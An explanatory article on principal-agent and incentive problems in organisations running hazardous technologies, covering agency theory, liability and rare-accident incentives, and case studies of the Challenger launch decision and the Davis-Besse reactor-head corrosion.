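# Principal-agent and incentive problems in organisations that develop high-risk technologies

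## What a principal-agent problem is, and why hazardous technology makes it worse

A principal-agent problem arises when a person or organisation (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), the interests of the two differ, and the principal cannot fully see or control what the agent does. Shareholders depend on managers in this way, and patients depend on doctors. The public depends on the companies that run reactors, build aircraft, sell medicines or train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and on the regulators that supervise them. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s to explain pay, insurance and the ownership of firms. It applies to dangerous technology because those who decide how much care to take often gain from speed or sales, while much of the harm from an accident falls on other people. (An "AI agent", meaning an AI system that carries out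 tasks, is a separate use of the word.)

In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, would not watch over it "with the same anxious vigilance" as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) opened *Theory of the Firm* with that passage. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. That authority creates the problem, because a principal who could specify every act in advance and check each one would have little to fear from an agent with different interests.

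### Hidden action and hidden information

Ross (1973) gave an early mathematical statement of the problem. The agent chooses an act, which leads to a partly random payoff, and each side tries to maximise its expected utility, meaning its satisfaction averaged over the possible outcomes. Because the payoff is partly random, the principal can't reliably infer from it what the agent did. A careless crew may go years without an accident, and a careful crew may have one through bad luck.

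*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two forms of information asymmetry, in which one side knows something the other does not. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, such as how closely an inspector looks at a weld. With hidden information, the principal may see the act but lacks a fact the agent has, and so cannot tell whether the act was the right one. For example, a regulator may watch a plant restart without having seen the latest test readings.

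Hidden action is often called moral hazard, which means taking too little care because someone else bears part of the loss or cannot observe the care taken. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* explains that the term comes from insurance, where people with home insurance may take less care to prevent fires.

Arrow also applied these terms to accidents and pollution. A driver who injures a stranger counts as the agent and the stranger as the principal, although neither hired the other. Similarly, a polluter is an agent and society is the principal. Arrow granted that this "may seem an odd use of language", but it draws attention to the lack of a contract in such cases. An employer can set the terms of pay before the work begins, whereas a person who lives downwind of a chemical plant never negotiated anything with its owners, so liability law and regulation have to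 take the place of a contract.

### From the public to the contractor

In a hazardous industry, many principal-agent relationships form chains, and most people in them are agents to someone above them and principals to someone below.

| Principal | Agent | What the principal has trouble seeing |
|---|---|---|
| The public, through its legislature | Regulator | How hard inspectors look, and what they let pass |
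| Regulator | Company | Defects and test results that the company keeps to itself |
| Shareholders | Board of directors | Whether directors question the managers' plans |
| Board | Managers | Shortcuts that keep a project on time or on budget |
| Managers | Engineers | Private doubts about a design |
| Company | Contractors | The quality of work inside a finished part |

The company is subject to two lines of authority. One runs from the public through the regulator and concerns harm to outsiders. The other runs from the shareholders through the board and mainly concerns the value of their shares. The board's task is to approve and monitor the managers' decisions. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations as different as partnerships and non-profits control agency problems by separating the people who ratify and monitor decisions from those who propose and carry them out. That separation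 gives protection only if the board learns what the managers know. The regulator needs the same information, and it may also come to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public, a failure political scientists and economists call regulatory capture.

The longer a chain of principals and agents is, the less likely a warning is to get through it, even if nobody lies. Suppose a contractor notices a fault, and the warning must pass to the company's engineer, then to a manager, the board and the regulator. If there is an 80% chance at each handover that the recipient gets the warning in usable form, the chance that it reaches the regulator is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

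### Agency cost

Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of a principal-agent relationship into three parts. Principals spend money on monitoring, which includes budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as inspection. Agents spend money on bonding, meaning guarantees that they will not harm the principal or will pay compensation if they do. The third part is the residual loss, the fall in the principal's welfare because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the principal. For a nuclear plant, inspectors' salaries are a monitoring cost, and an independent audit that the operator volunteers to pay for is a bonding cost. The residual loss includes any extra accident risk that remains despite both.

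The residual loss is seldom zero, and a sensible principal would not try to eliminate it, because monitoring is worth buying only until the next dollar spent on it prevents less than a dollar of harm. An accident alone is therefore weak evidence that the overseers did their job badly.

Jensen and Meckling confined their analysis to owners and top managers, though they noted that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, in universities and government bureaus as well as firms. They also warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions, because they saw it as a legal fiction that connects contracts among people whose aims conflict. Their warning is useful when reading accident reports, where "the company knew" may mean that one engineer knew, that the engineer's manager chose not to ask, and that the directors did not know.

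Investors who expect managers to waste money can offer less for a company's shares, so the people selling the shares bear the expected loss. People who live near a hazardous plant have no comparable price they can lower in response to the risk they face.

### Several principals at once

A company that runs dangerous equipment answers to its owners, lenders, a safety regulator and perhaps a price regulator. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models an agent with several principals, each of whom sets rewards and penalties independently, and the agent responds only to their sum. If a safety regulator raises the penalty for running a plant with a known defect by $1m a day, and the owners pay managers an extra $1m a day to keep it open, the managers face the same choice as before.

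Bernheim and Whinston proved that the principals' combined incentive scheme induces the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, though that action may not be the one the principals would have chosen together. If they could have obtained the ideal action at the ideal cost by cooperating, they can also do so separately. But if hidden action would have left them short of that ideal even when cooperating, acting separately will generally leave them worse off still, so divided oversight does harm where oversight was already difficult.

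Having several principals can weaken oversight even when they agree. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, studied two legislative committees that both value the same agency project. Either can pay for an audit, which may uncover the agency's true costs, and both see the findings, so each is tempted to let the other pay. For example, if an audit costs $6m and is worth $4m to each committee, neither will order it, even though it is worth $8m to the two together. In some versions of the model, a better audit technique leaves the committees worse off, because one committee's audit becomes good enough for the other to stop auditing. For some audit costs, however, the committees do as much checking as they jointly need, and a committee that wins publicity from exposing waste has its own reason to pay.

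### Paying for output when safety is hard to measure

A principal who cannot watch the agent can still pay for results, but this works badly when the job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used the example of factory workers who must both produce goods and look after the machines. Paying them per piece raises production but leads them to neglect the machines. Similarly, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because standard tests don't measure them.

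The simplest version takes a few lines. Let a plant manager divide effort between output, e₁, which the owner can measure, and safety, e₂, which the owner cannot. The owner pays a fixed salary w plus a bonus b for each unit of output. Effort of either kind tires the manager, at a cost of (e₁ + e₂)²/2. The manager chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximise

w + b·e₁ − (e₁ + e₂)²/2.

One more unit of either kind of effort costs the manager e₁ + e₂, but only output effort earns the bonus b. The manager therefore sets e₂ = 0 and raises output effort until its marginal cost equals the bonus, at e₁ = b. Doubling the bonus doubles output effort but leaves safety effort at zero.

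In this bare version, a manager without a bonus does no work at all, so the owner cannot solve the problem by dropping the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed, more realistically, that people are content to work up to some limit and need extra pay only to go beyond it. If that limit is 10 units, the cost of effort becomes (e₁ + e₂ − 10)²/2. With no bonus, the manager now works 10 units, does not mind how they are split, and will follow an instruction to spend five on each task. With a bonus of 2, the manager works 12 units, all of them on output. If the plant's value to its owner is e₁ × e₂, so that production and safety are each worthless without the other, the plant is worth 25 under the plain salary and nothing under the bonus.

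Their general result is that when the principal cannot measure an essential task, and that task draws on the same attention as one the principal can measure, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even for an agent who does not mind risk. They offered this result as a reason why homeowners rarely include a bonus for punctual completion in a remodelling contract, although delays are common and the date is easy to check. The builder could meet the date by neglecting work that is harder to check.

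How far this applies to safety depends on whether output and safety compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that if effort on one task makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measured task grows stronger. Good maintenance can reduce unplanned shutdowns, so where that effect is large, a bonus for running hours may also encourage some safety work. It will not encourage precautions against an accident so rare that it hardly affects running hours. The prediction of zero safety effort also leaves out conscience, professional pride and the fear of prosecution. The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cited came from less dangerous businesses. Consistent with their theory, fast-food franchisees, who own their outlets, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive pay.

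Their other remedy is to split the job. If one person handles the tasks that are easy to measure and another handles the rest, the owner can reward production strongly without drawing anyone away from safety. This is an economic argument for having separate safety staff, whose job is to find risks and object to them. The split protects their time but does not oblige the production side to listen to them.

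### When the harm is larger than the firm

Even if managers serve the owners perfectly, the owners' interests can still differ from the public's, because a firm can lose no more than it has. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the full harm for which a court might hold it liable. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects the care a party takes. A party with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

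For example, a firm could spend $200m on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100bn accident from 2% to 1%. The firm is strictly liable, so it must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was.

| Whose loss | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Gain from a $200m precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone harmed | $2bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Firm with $5bn of assets | $100m | $50m | $50m |
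| Firm with $20bn of assets | $400m | $200m | $200m |

The $200m precaution is worth $1bn to the public but only $50m to a firm with $5bn of assets, so the firm skips it. The owners would break even only if the firm had $20bn of assets. Shavell treated care as effort rather than cash, which simplifies the mathematics. If the $200m is instead deducted from the smaller firm's assets, its gain from the precaution rises to $52m, and it still skips the precaution.

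The liability rule makes some difference. Under negligence, a firm that has taken due care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Buying the precaution then removes the whole expected penalty instead of half, which would make it worthwhile for a firm with $10bn. It would still not be worthwhile for the firm with $5bn, since the precaution's $200m cost exceeds even the full expected penalty of $100m. Shavell concluded more generally that the problem is less severe under negligence, but MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can induce more care than negligence when care costs money.

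Limited assets also affect whether a firm enters the business. The activity in the example costs society $1.2bn even when the firm takes the precaution ($200m for the precaution and $1bn in expected harm). A firm with $5bn that skips the precaution expects to bear only $100m of the cost, so it will go ahead with a project that earns $150m. Firms can also change how much of their wealth is exposed to liability. When the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and cargo owners immediately looked for ways to reduce their exposure.

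Concern for reputation does not necessarily fill the gap. The firm would lose future customers after an accident, but the value of their business is part of what the firm is worth, so the $5bn can already include it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure does more to prevent harm to a product's buyers than harm to bystanders, who were never customers. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also describes charity hazard, in which a firm that expects a government rescue has even less to lose.

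Compulsory insurance is the obvious remedy, but its effect depends on how well the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. A firm will take the right precautions if its premium reflects them, but otherwise full cover removes its remaining reason to take care. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) imagined a utility worth $200m that must carry a $1bn policy, and that might then economise on inspections and training because the insurer cannot observe them. He also considered barring firms with too little capital, which would exclude some firms that could have paid for the expected harm, though not for the worst case.

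A very large company could pay the $100bn, so its owners would want the precaution, but their managers might not. Managers are also judgment-proof, and at much lower damages than their companies. A manager with $20m in personal wealth and a bonus of 1% of any cost saving would gain $2m by skipping the precaution. Skipping it raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so even if an accident would take all the manager's wealth, the expected loss is $200,000.

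### Why rare accidents make everything harder

These figures describe a tail risk, the risk of a rare but very large loss. Rarity weakens each tool a principal would normally use.

Care is hard to verify when its only visible result is the absence of accidents. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on contract theory, the harder it is to separate a manager's effort from other influences on results, the less pay should depend on performance. Accident records are an extreme case of this difficulty. If the 2% and 1% above are yearly chances of an accident, a careless plant has an 82% chance of a decade without one, and a careful plant has a 90% chance. An observer who initially thought the two kinds of plant equally likely would, after ten years without an accident, put the probability that the plant is careful at about 53%. Reaching 90% would take more than two centuries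 without an accident. People inside an organisation tend to be more reassured by a clean record than they should be, and may come to accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has followed so far, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

Timing also makes the problem worse. The saving from a skipped precaution appears in the same year's accounts. A manager who skips it every year for five years and then leaves has a 90% chance of collecting the bonuses and being gone before any accident happens.

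Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, worked out the best contract for this situation. In their model, a business earns steady profits but suffers large losses at random. The manager's effort, which the principal cannot observe, makes these losses less frequent, and each costs more than the manager could pay. Under the best contract, the manager earns nothing until a long enough period has passed without a loss. When a loss occurs, payments stop and the wait begins again. After further losses, the principal stops investing and then shrinks the business, because the threat of a pay cut does little to motivate a manager who has almost nothing left to lose.

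Delaying pay helps because it keeps the manager's money at stake, even though a clean record provides little information. It is hard for the principal, who must be able to hold pay back for years and keep the promise. The principal in the model also covers the losses, but a board that gains from this year's savings is in a weaker position to insist on the delay, and a manager with another job offer may not accept it.

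### Coordination failure

Some failures would persist even if every agent served its principal faithfully. In a coordination failure, several parties each act sensibly given their own aims, but together they reach a result that all of them like less than another they could have reached. Gailmard's committees, each leaving the audit to the other, are one example. Trout describes another among developers of the most advanced AI. A serious accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, yet each company pays the full cost of its own precautions and receives only part of the benefit. Rival developers that each fear falling behind if they slow down alone may be in a similar position. Changing how one company pays its managers does not solve this, because those managers may already be doing what their owners want. A solution has to bind several parties at once, through a common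 rule or an agreement that each can check the others are keeping.

### Four questions for each case

The model provides four questions to ask about a real decision, and they apply equally to a shuttle launch, a drug trial and the release of an AI model.

- Who gained from going ahead? The answer should name people and their rewards, such as a bonus, a promotion or a contract, because a company's profit may mean little to the person who signs the form.
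- Who bore the loss? If the decision-makers stood to lose as much as anyone, moral hazard explains little.
- Who knew of the risk, and when? A danger that nobody had recognised points to ignorance, unless someone had a reason not to look.
- Who could have stopped it? An engineer may know of a fault and lack the authority to act, while a director has the authority and has never heard of the fault.

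Nearly everyone in a business gains something from output, so a motive is easy to find after an accident. Showing that incentives caused the harm also requires evidence that someone who knew of the danger and could have acted on it held back because of the reward, and would probably have chosen differently without it. Arrow gave a good reason for caution with the example of doctors, who fit the theory almost perfectly because their patients cannot judge their diligence, yet whose fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. Training, professional ethics and reputation provide much of the motivation that, in the theory, comes from pay. Engineers and safety officers also have professional codes, and in some organisations they have followed those codes despite strong financial pressure.

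## The Challenger launch decision: were incentives the cause?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from leaking through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the booster motors, had advised the US space agency, NASA, not to launch because the cold might stop the rings from sealing. Thiokol's managers reversed that advice the same night. Challenger has become a standard example of managers trading safety for schedule and profit. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to document such a trade when she studied the case, but she concluded that nobody had made one.

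### The evening of 27 January

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced doubts about the joint back to 1977. A pressure test that year showed the joint's metal parts bending away from each other, although Thiokol had expected them to press together. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981. The commission found that as more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. In July 1985 Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the seals, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it for six flights in a row.

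The forecast for the morning of 28 January was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past them and blackened the grease behind them. In a teleconference with NASA that began at 8:45 pm, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would seal more slowly, comparing it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge, but he could not say how much more slowly. Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F (24°C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

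George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and he accepted that he may have said it could delay the launch until April. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided among themselves to recommend launch. NASA asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

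When Lund later tried to explain his change of mind, he testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its motors were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not prove it.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer". Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, then decided not to report the dispute to the two officials above him in the launch chain, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), however, found no evidence that telling them would have changed the outcome. Officials at all levels had already heard about the joint's problems, and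 after a briefing at headquarters in August 1985 they had accepted Thiokol's conclusion that it was safe to keep flying.

### Schedule, fees and a contract under negotiation

NASA had promised the government and commercial customers cheap, routine flights, and in 1985 it projected 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, though the Rogers Commission doubted it could have flown that many. Many contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. The House committee concluded that the push for 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe launches, and that some of the pressure came from Congress. NASA had also cut its safety, reliability and quality staff by 71% from the 1970 level.

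Pressure to fly on a particular day explains less of the launch decision than the proposed temperature limit does. NASA had called off a launch on 27 January because of cross winds, and Thiokol first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. A minimum launch temperature of 53°F was more threatening because it would have ruled out many winter launches of a vehicle that NASA was presenting as operational.

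The financial incentives are easier to trace, because the House committee and *Space Shuttle Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, both described the terms under which Thiokol built the motors.

| Contract term | Amount | Effect on Thiokol's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Costs below target | Thiokol kept 60% of the saving | Favoured spending less |
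| Late delivery | $100,000–200,000 per unit | Discouraged a redesign that held up production |
| Successful flight of a whole block of motors | Up to 12.5% added to the fee | Rewarded avoiding failure, but not repairing a seal that had held |
| Loss of a shuttle or crew because a motor fell short of its specification | $10m off the fee | Discouraged taking a chance on disaster |
| Damaged seals on a successful flight | No penalty | Gave no reason to treat damage as urgent |

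By the time of the accident, Thiokol had earned $6.9m for keeping costs down and $2.4m for successful flights, on top of about $38m for the basic work. The contract fits the multitask problem, because it paid for what NASA could count, and a partly burned seal on a successful flight cost Thiokol nothing. The House committee counted more than 25 occurrences of ring damage or leakage, and NASA never reduced Thiokol's fee for any of them. Thompson told the committee that his proposed short-term fix would probably have delayed deliveries by a month or two. But GAO noted that NASA was already paying Thiokol its costs plus a fee to redesign the joint, so the company could also make money from the repair.

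On the night of the decision, the written contract terms favoured waiting. NASA had already accepted the motors, so postponing the launch would not have triggered a late-delivery penalty, while a disaster would have triggered a $10m penalty. But the deterrent was weak. If a manager thought the cold raised the chance of disaster by one percentage point, that added only $100,000 to the expected penalty, about the same as the penalty for one late delivery.

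A bigger sum depended on NASA's goodwill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*, talks on a contract for another 120 boosters had begun two weeks before the launch. Thiokol had been the only supplier since 1973, and analysts estimated that the work brought in $300m to $400m a year. In December NASA had announced that it would look for a second supplier once the new contract ended, which a NASA official said had helped lower Thiokol's price. A company spokesman denied that the talks had affected the launch decision, and said that a competitor would need at least five years to start taking business away. Nobody mentioned the negotiations in the testimony about the caucus that the Rogers Commission quoted. The negotiations gave Thiokol a motive to please NASA, but there is no direct evidence that anyone acted on it.

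The settlement suggests that a sole supplier had little reason to fear the $10m penalty. Thiokol gave up $10m voluntarily, on condition that NASA did not formally find it responsible, and did about $505m of redesign and recovery work at cost. NASA had considered suing but feared that a long court case would harm the space programme. GAO found that, even after the deduction, the maximum fee under the restructured contract rose from $84.4m to $86m.

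### Vaughan's search for a deliberate trade

Vaughan at first believed the incentive explanation. She said in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report seemed to show "amoral, calculating managers" who broke rules under production pressure. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes the general model behind that reading, in which a firm breaks a rule when it expects the gain to outweigh the likely penalty. She then went to the National Archives to read the documents and interviews the commission had collected, and interviewed participants herself. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* appeared in 1996.

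The waivers were the first evidence that Vaughan came to see differently. At NASA a waiver was an established procedure in which managers recorded a problem and gave technical reasons for flying anyway, although to an outsider six waivers of a launch constraint look like six broken rules. Vaughan recounted in *Theorizing disaster* that finding her own mistakes led her to find mistakes in the documentary record, and that her study became a revision of the accepted history. When she later spoke to Times Higher Education for *Risk in the rules*, she called the violations "alleged".

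Vaughan next followed the joint from flight to flight and found a repeating sequence. Engineers noticed damage and treated it as a possible danger. They tested and analysed it, found a reason to think the joint would still hold, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew and came back, and the accepted damage became the standard against which they judged the next case. She called this process the normalisation of deviance. The engineers had evidence for their reasoning. In tests, rings with cuts 0.125 inches deep had still sealed, while the worst damage found on a primary ring in this type of joint was 0.053 inches.

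The engineers had shared these judgements, which weakens any account in which managers overrode people who knew better. In a presentation in August 1985, Thiokol called continued flight safe if the joints passed certain checks. Boisjoly, the strongest opponent of the launch, testified that test results had made him comfortable with flying under normal circumstances. No one had assembled the most informative data either. Every launch below 61°F had left signs of heat damage or leakage, compared with four of the 21 launches in warmer air. The charts on 27 January concentrated on flights with damage and left out most of the others.

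Vaughan explained the rest by two features of the organisation. One was a "culture of production", in which people accepted schedules and tight budgets as a normal part of the job. The other was "structural secrecy", in which layers of hierarchy and specialisation kept information from people who needed it, even when nobody hid it. On her reading, the participants in the teleconference mostly followed the rules they knew. In NASA's engineering culture, people were expected to support their arguments with numbers, which Boisjoly did not have.

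She also examined NASA's choice of Thiokol in 1973, which critics had cited as a case of putting low cost ahead of safety. Cost did decide the choice, but the selection officials thought the technical weaknesses of Thiokol's bid were easy to correct, according to the Rogers Commission, and they praised the joint with two rings as an improvement in reliability.

Vaughan's evidence is strongest on what people believed before January 1986 and weaker on the last night. Formal documents record technical reasons, and a manager worried about a customer would be unlikely to write that down. The House committee also thought that Reinartz might have broken NASA policy by not reporting the teleconference to Moore, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on conformity. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued with Mulloy and Reinartz for a delay while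 his colleagues were off the line. According to *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), his 2009 memoir differs somewhat from Vaughan's account and describes production pressure.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader objection to incentive explanations in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however well people are motivated, and extra safety devices may add to the complexity.

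Challenger fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents badly. A single joint failed in a way that engineers had described years earlier, and there were hours to stop the launch. Perrow did not count it as a normal accident. In the 1999 edition of his book, he attributed it to managers' power over engineers and complained that Vaughan's explanation had substituted culture for power.

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied how some organisations run hazardous systems for years with very few serious accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor could halt a landing, and in busy periods decisions passed to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. In one well-known episode, a seaman who reported losing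 a tool on deck was commended, even though the report forced the ship to divert aircraft already in the air. By contrast, nobody at NASA or Thiokol thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference of 27 January.

This research is evidence against the idea that complexity makes disaster unavoidable, but not against the role of incentives, since the commendation was a reward for stopping work. The sample is also favourable, because the navy is not paid per landing and any organisation can look highly reliable until its first disaster. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared the two theories using near-accidents with US nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's.

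### Pressure without a conscious trade

Most of the evidence suggests that the managers did not knowingly trade lives for money. If they had, they should have believed that the launch was dangerous and tried to keep the objections quiet. But the engineers made their case to NASA on an open line, and Hardy said he would accept a recommendation against launching. Mulloy's conversation with Aldrich at about 11:30 that night is more troubling. They discussed bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but Mulloy did not mention the O-rings. He testified that the dispute belonged at his own level and that Thiokol had resolved it. That belief would explain his silence, but so would fear of how Aldrich would respond.

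Vaughan's findings make it unlikely that anyone consciously traded safety for money, but incentives may still have influenced what people came to believe. The multitask model does not require a conscious trade. Years of paying for cost savings and deliveries, with no penalty for damaged seals, could produce the culture Vaughan described. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that incentives commonly shape organisational culture this way, drawing effort towards functionality and away from assessing risk.

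The reversal inside Thiokol is the best evidence that pressure affected judgement that night. Managers and engineers worked for the same firm and had seen the same charts. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching, and the people responsible for the business changed the recommendation. Lund changed his mind after Mason asked him to think as a manager. Other testimony counts against this reading. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and Hardy, who had no contract to win, testified that none of the advisers he consulted at Marshall disagreed with him. Schedule and commercial pressure probably helped to decide which side had to prove its case. We cannot tell from the testimony whether Thiokol's managers would have kept to their original recommendation with a less important customer.

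Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. Foam broke off its fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and damaged a wing, and the crew of seven died on re-entry. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights. Days after the accident the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, said of these strikes, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan remarked that Dittemore's predecessor might have said the same about the O-rings. Engineers who asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit found that they had to show the shuttle was unsafe before managers would look, the same demand Boisjoly had faced in 1986.

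The Columbia Accident Investigation Board endorsed much of Vaughan's account, but this was not independent confirmation. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* records that she joined the board's staff and largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The board did add new evidence of schedule pressure. NASA's leadership had committed itself to finishing the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and after foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers kept flying while the investigation continued. Although the board blamed NASA's culture, one of its main remedies was to change responsibilities within the agency. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would rule on every waiver of a technical requirement, be funded directly by headquarters, and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

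## The Davis-Besse reactor and the incentives of US nuclear operators

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor. The reactor was shut down for inspection and refuelling, and the hole had not caused an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, had asked for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the owner, FirstEnergy, had persuaded it to wait until mid-February. Research on the whole US fleet has found little sign that reactors became less safe when their owners had more to gain from running them, although Davis-Besse looks like a clear case of trading safety for output.

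### A hole in the reactor head

Davis-Besse's reactor heats pressurised water containing boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. The steel lid of the reactor vessel, called the vessel head, weighs 80 tons and is 18 feet across and six inches thick, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review of the case for Congress. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the lid. Some of them had cracked, and water seeped out and evaporated, leaving boric acid that corroded the steel, probably for several years.

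The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that only 6.35 mm of stainless steel remained where there had been 165 mm of carbon steel. The stainless steel was the vessel's inner lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the vessel. If the back-up systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

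Plant staff had seen the acid for years. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, told the Ohio public broadcaster Ideastream (2002) that by 1998 the crystals were so thick that nobody could see the metal underneath. An NRC official described staff breaking deposits off the head with crowbars. The plant's air coolers had needed no cleaning for several years, but in 1999 they needed it nine times. FirstEnergy attributed the coolers' reddish-brown colour to corrosion in the coolers themselves. Nuclear Engineering International quoted the company as later saying that the various signs "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised".

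NRC inspectors stationed at the plant knew about the deposits on the head and about air monitors clogged with boric acid. During the refuelling stop in 2000, one inspector was shown rust and acid on the head. But the inspectors did not know what such signs could mean, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have known. GAO also found that the NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout the years when the corrosion was probably under way, and therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The agency's managers later accepted that its work during the 2000 stop showed an "institutional failure", according to Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*.

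FirstEnergy's own root-cause analysis, completed in August 2002, blamed a focus on production that management had established, combined with a practice of doing the minimum that the rules required. This fits the multitask problem, because output is easier to measure than the condition of a vessel head. But FirstEnergy needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactor when it wrote the analysis, so it had a reason to blame a problem that new managers could fix. A focus on production also does not show that pay was the cause, since habit, or pride in a plant that rarely shuts down, can produce it too.

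### How 31 December became 16 February

In 2001, after another plant found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs thoroughly by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. A thorough inspection meant shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy had already scheduled a refuelling stop for the end of March 2002 and asked to inspect then, which would have saved it a separate shutdown.

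On paper, FirstEnergy had to show that it was safe to keep running the reactor, whereas Challenger's engineers had been expected to show that it was unsafe to launch. The NRC staff at first decided that the company had not met several safety criteria, and they drafted an order to shut down the plant. After long discussions, the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February.

The staff supported the delay with an estimate of how much the possible cracks added to the risk of an accident. GAO's three outside experts, all professors of engineering, thought the estimate was too low. The NRC had not worked out how uncertain the estimate was, and the experts thought a proper analysis would have shown so much uncertainty that its value was doubtful. Even this estimate was above the level of risk the agency generally accepts. NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, quotes an NRC paper in which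 the staff conceded that the risk could exceed the normal guidelines but judged it not "undue".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so its staff used the rules for changes to a plant's licence. For more than a year, they gave no written rationale for letting Davis-Besse delay its shutdown, and the Government Accountability Office said it could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable.

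In a report of 30 December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, found that staff had allowed the delay in large part because they were worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to the trade magazine ENR. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for all five commissioners. In *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) partly accepted one of the five findings, that staff should have documented their decision sooner, and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". In a letter to the New York Times, Meserve (2003) insisted that a safety judgment had guided the decision and that nobody had known about the corrosion.

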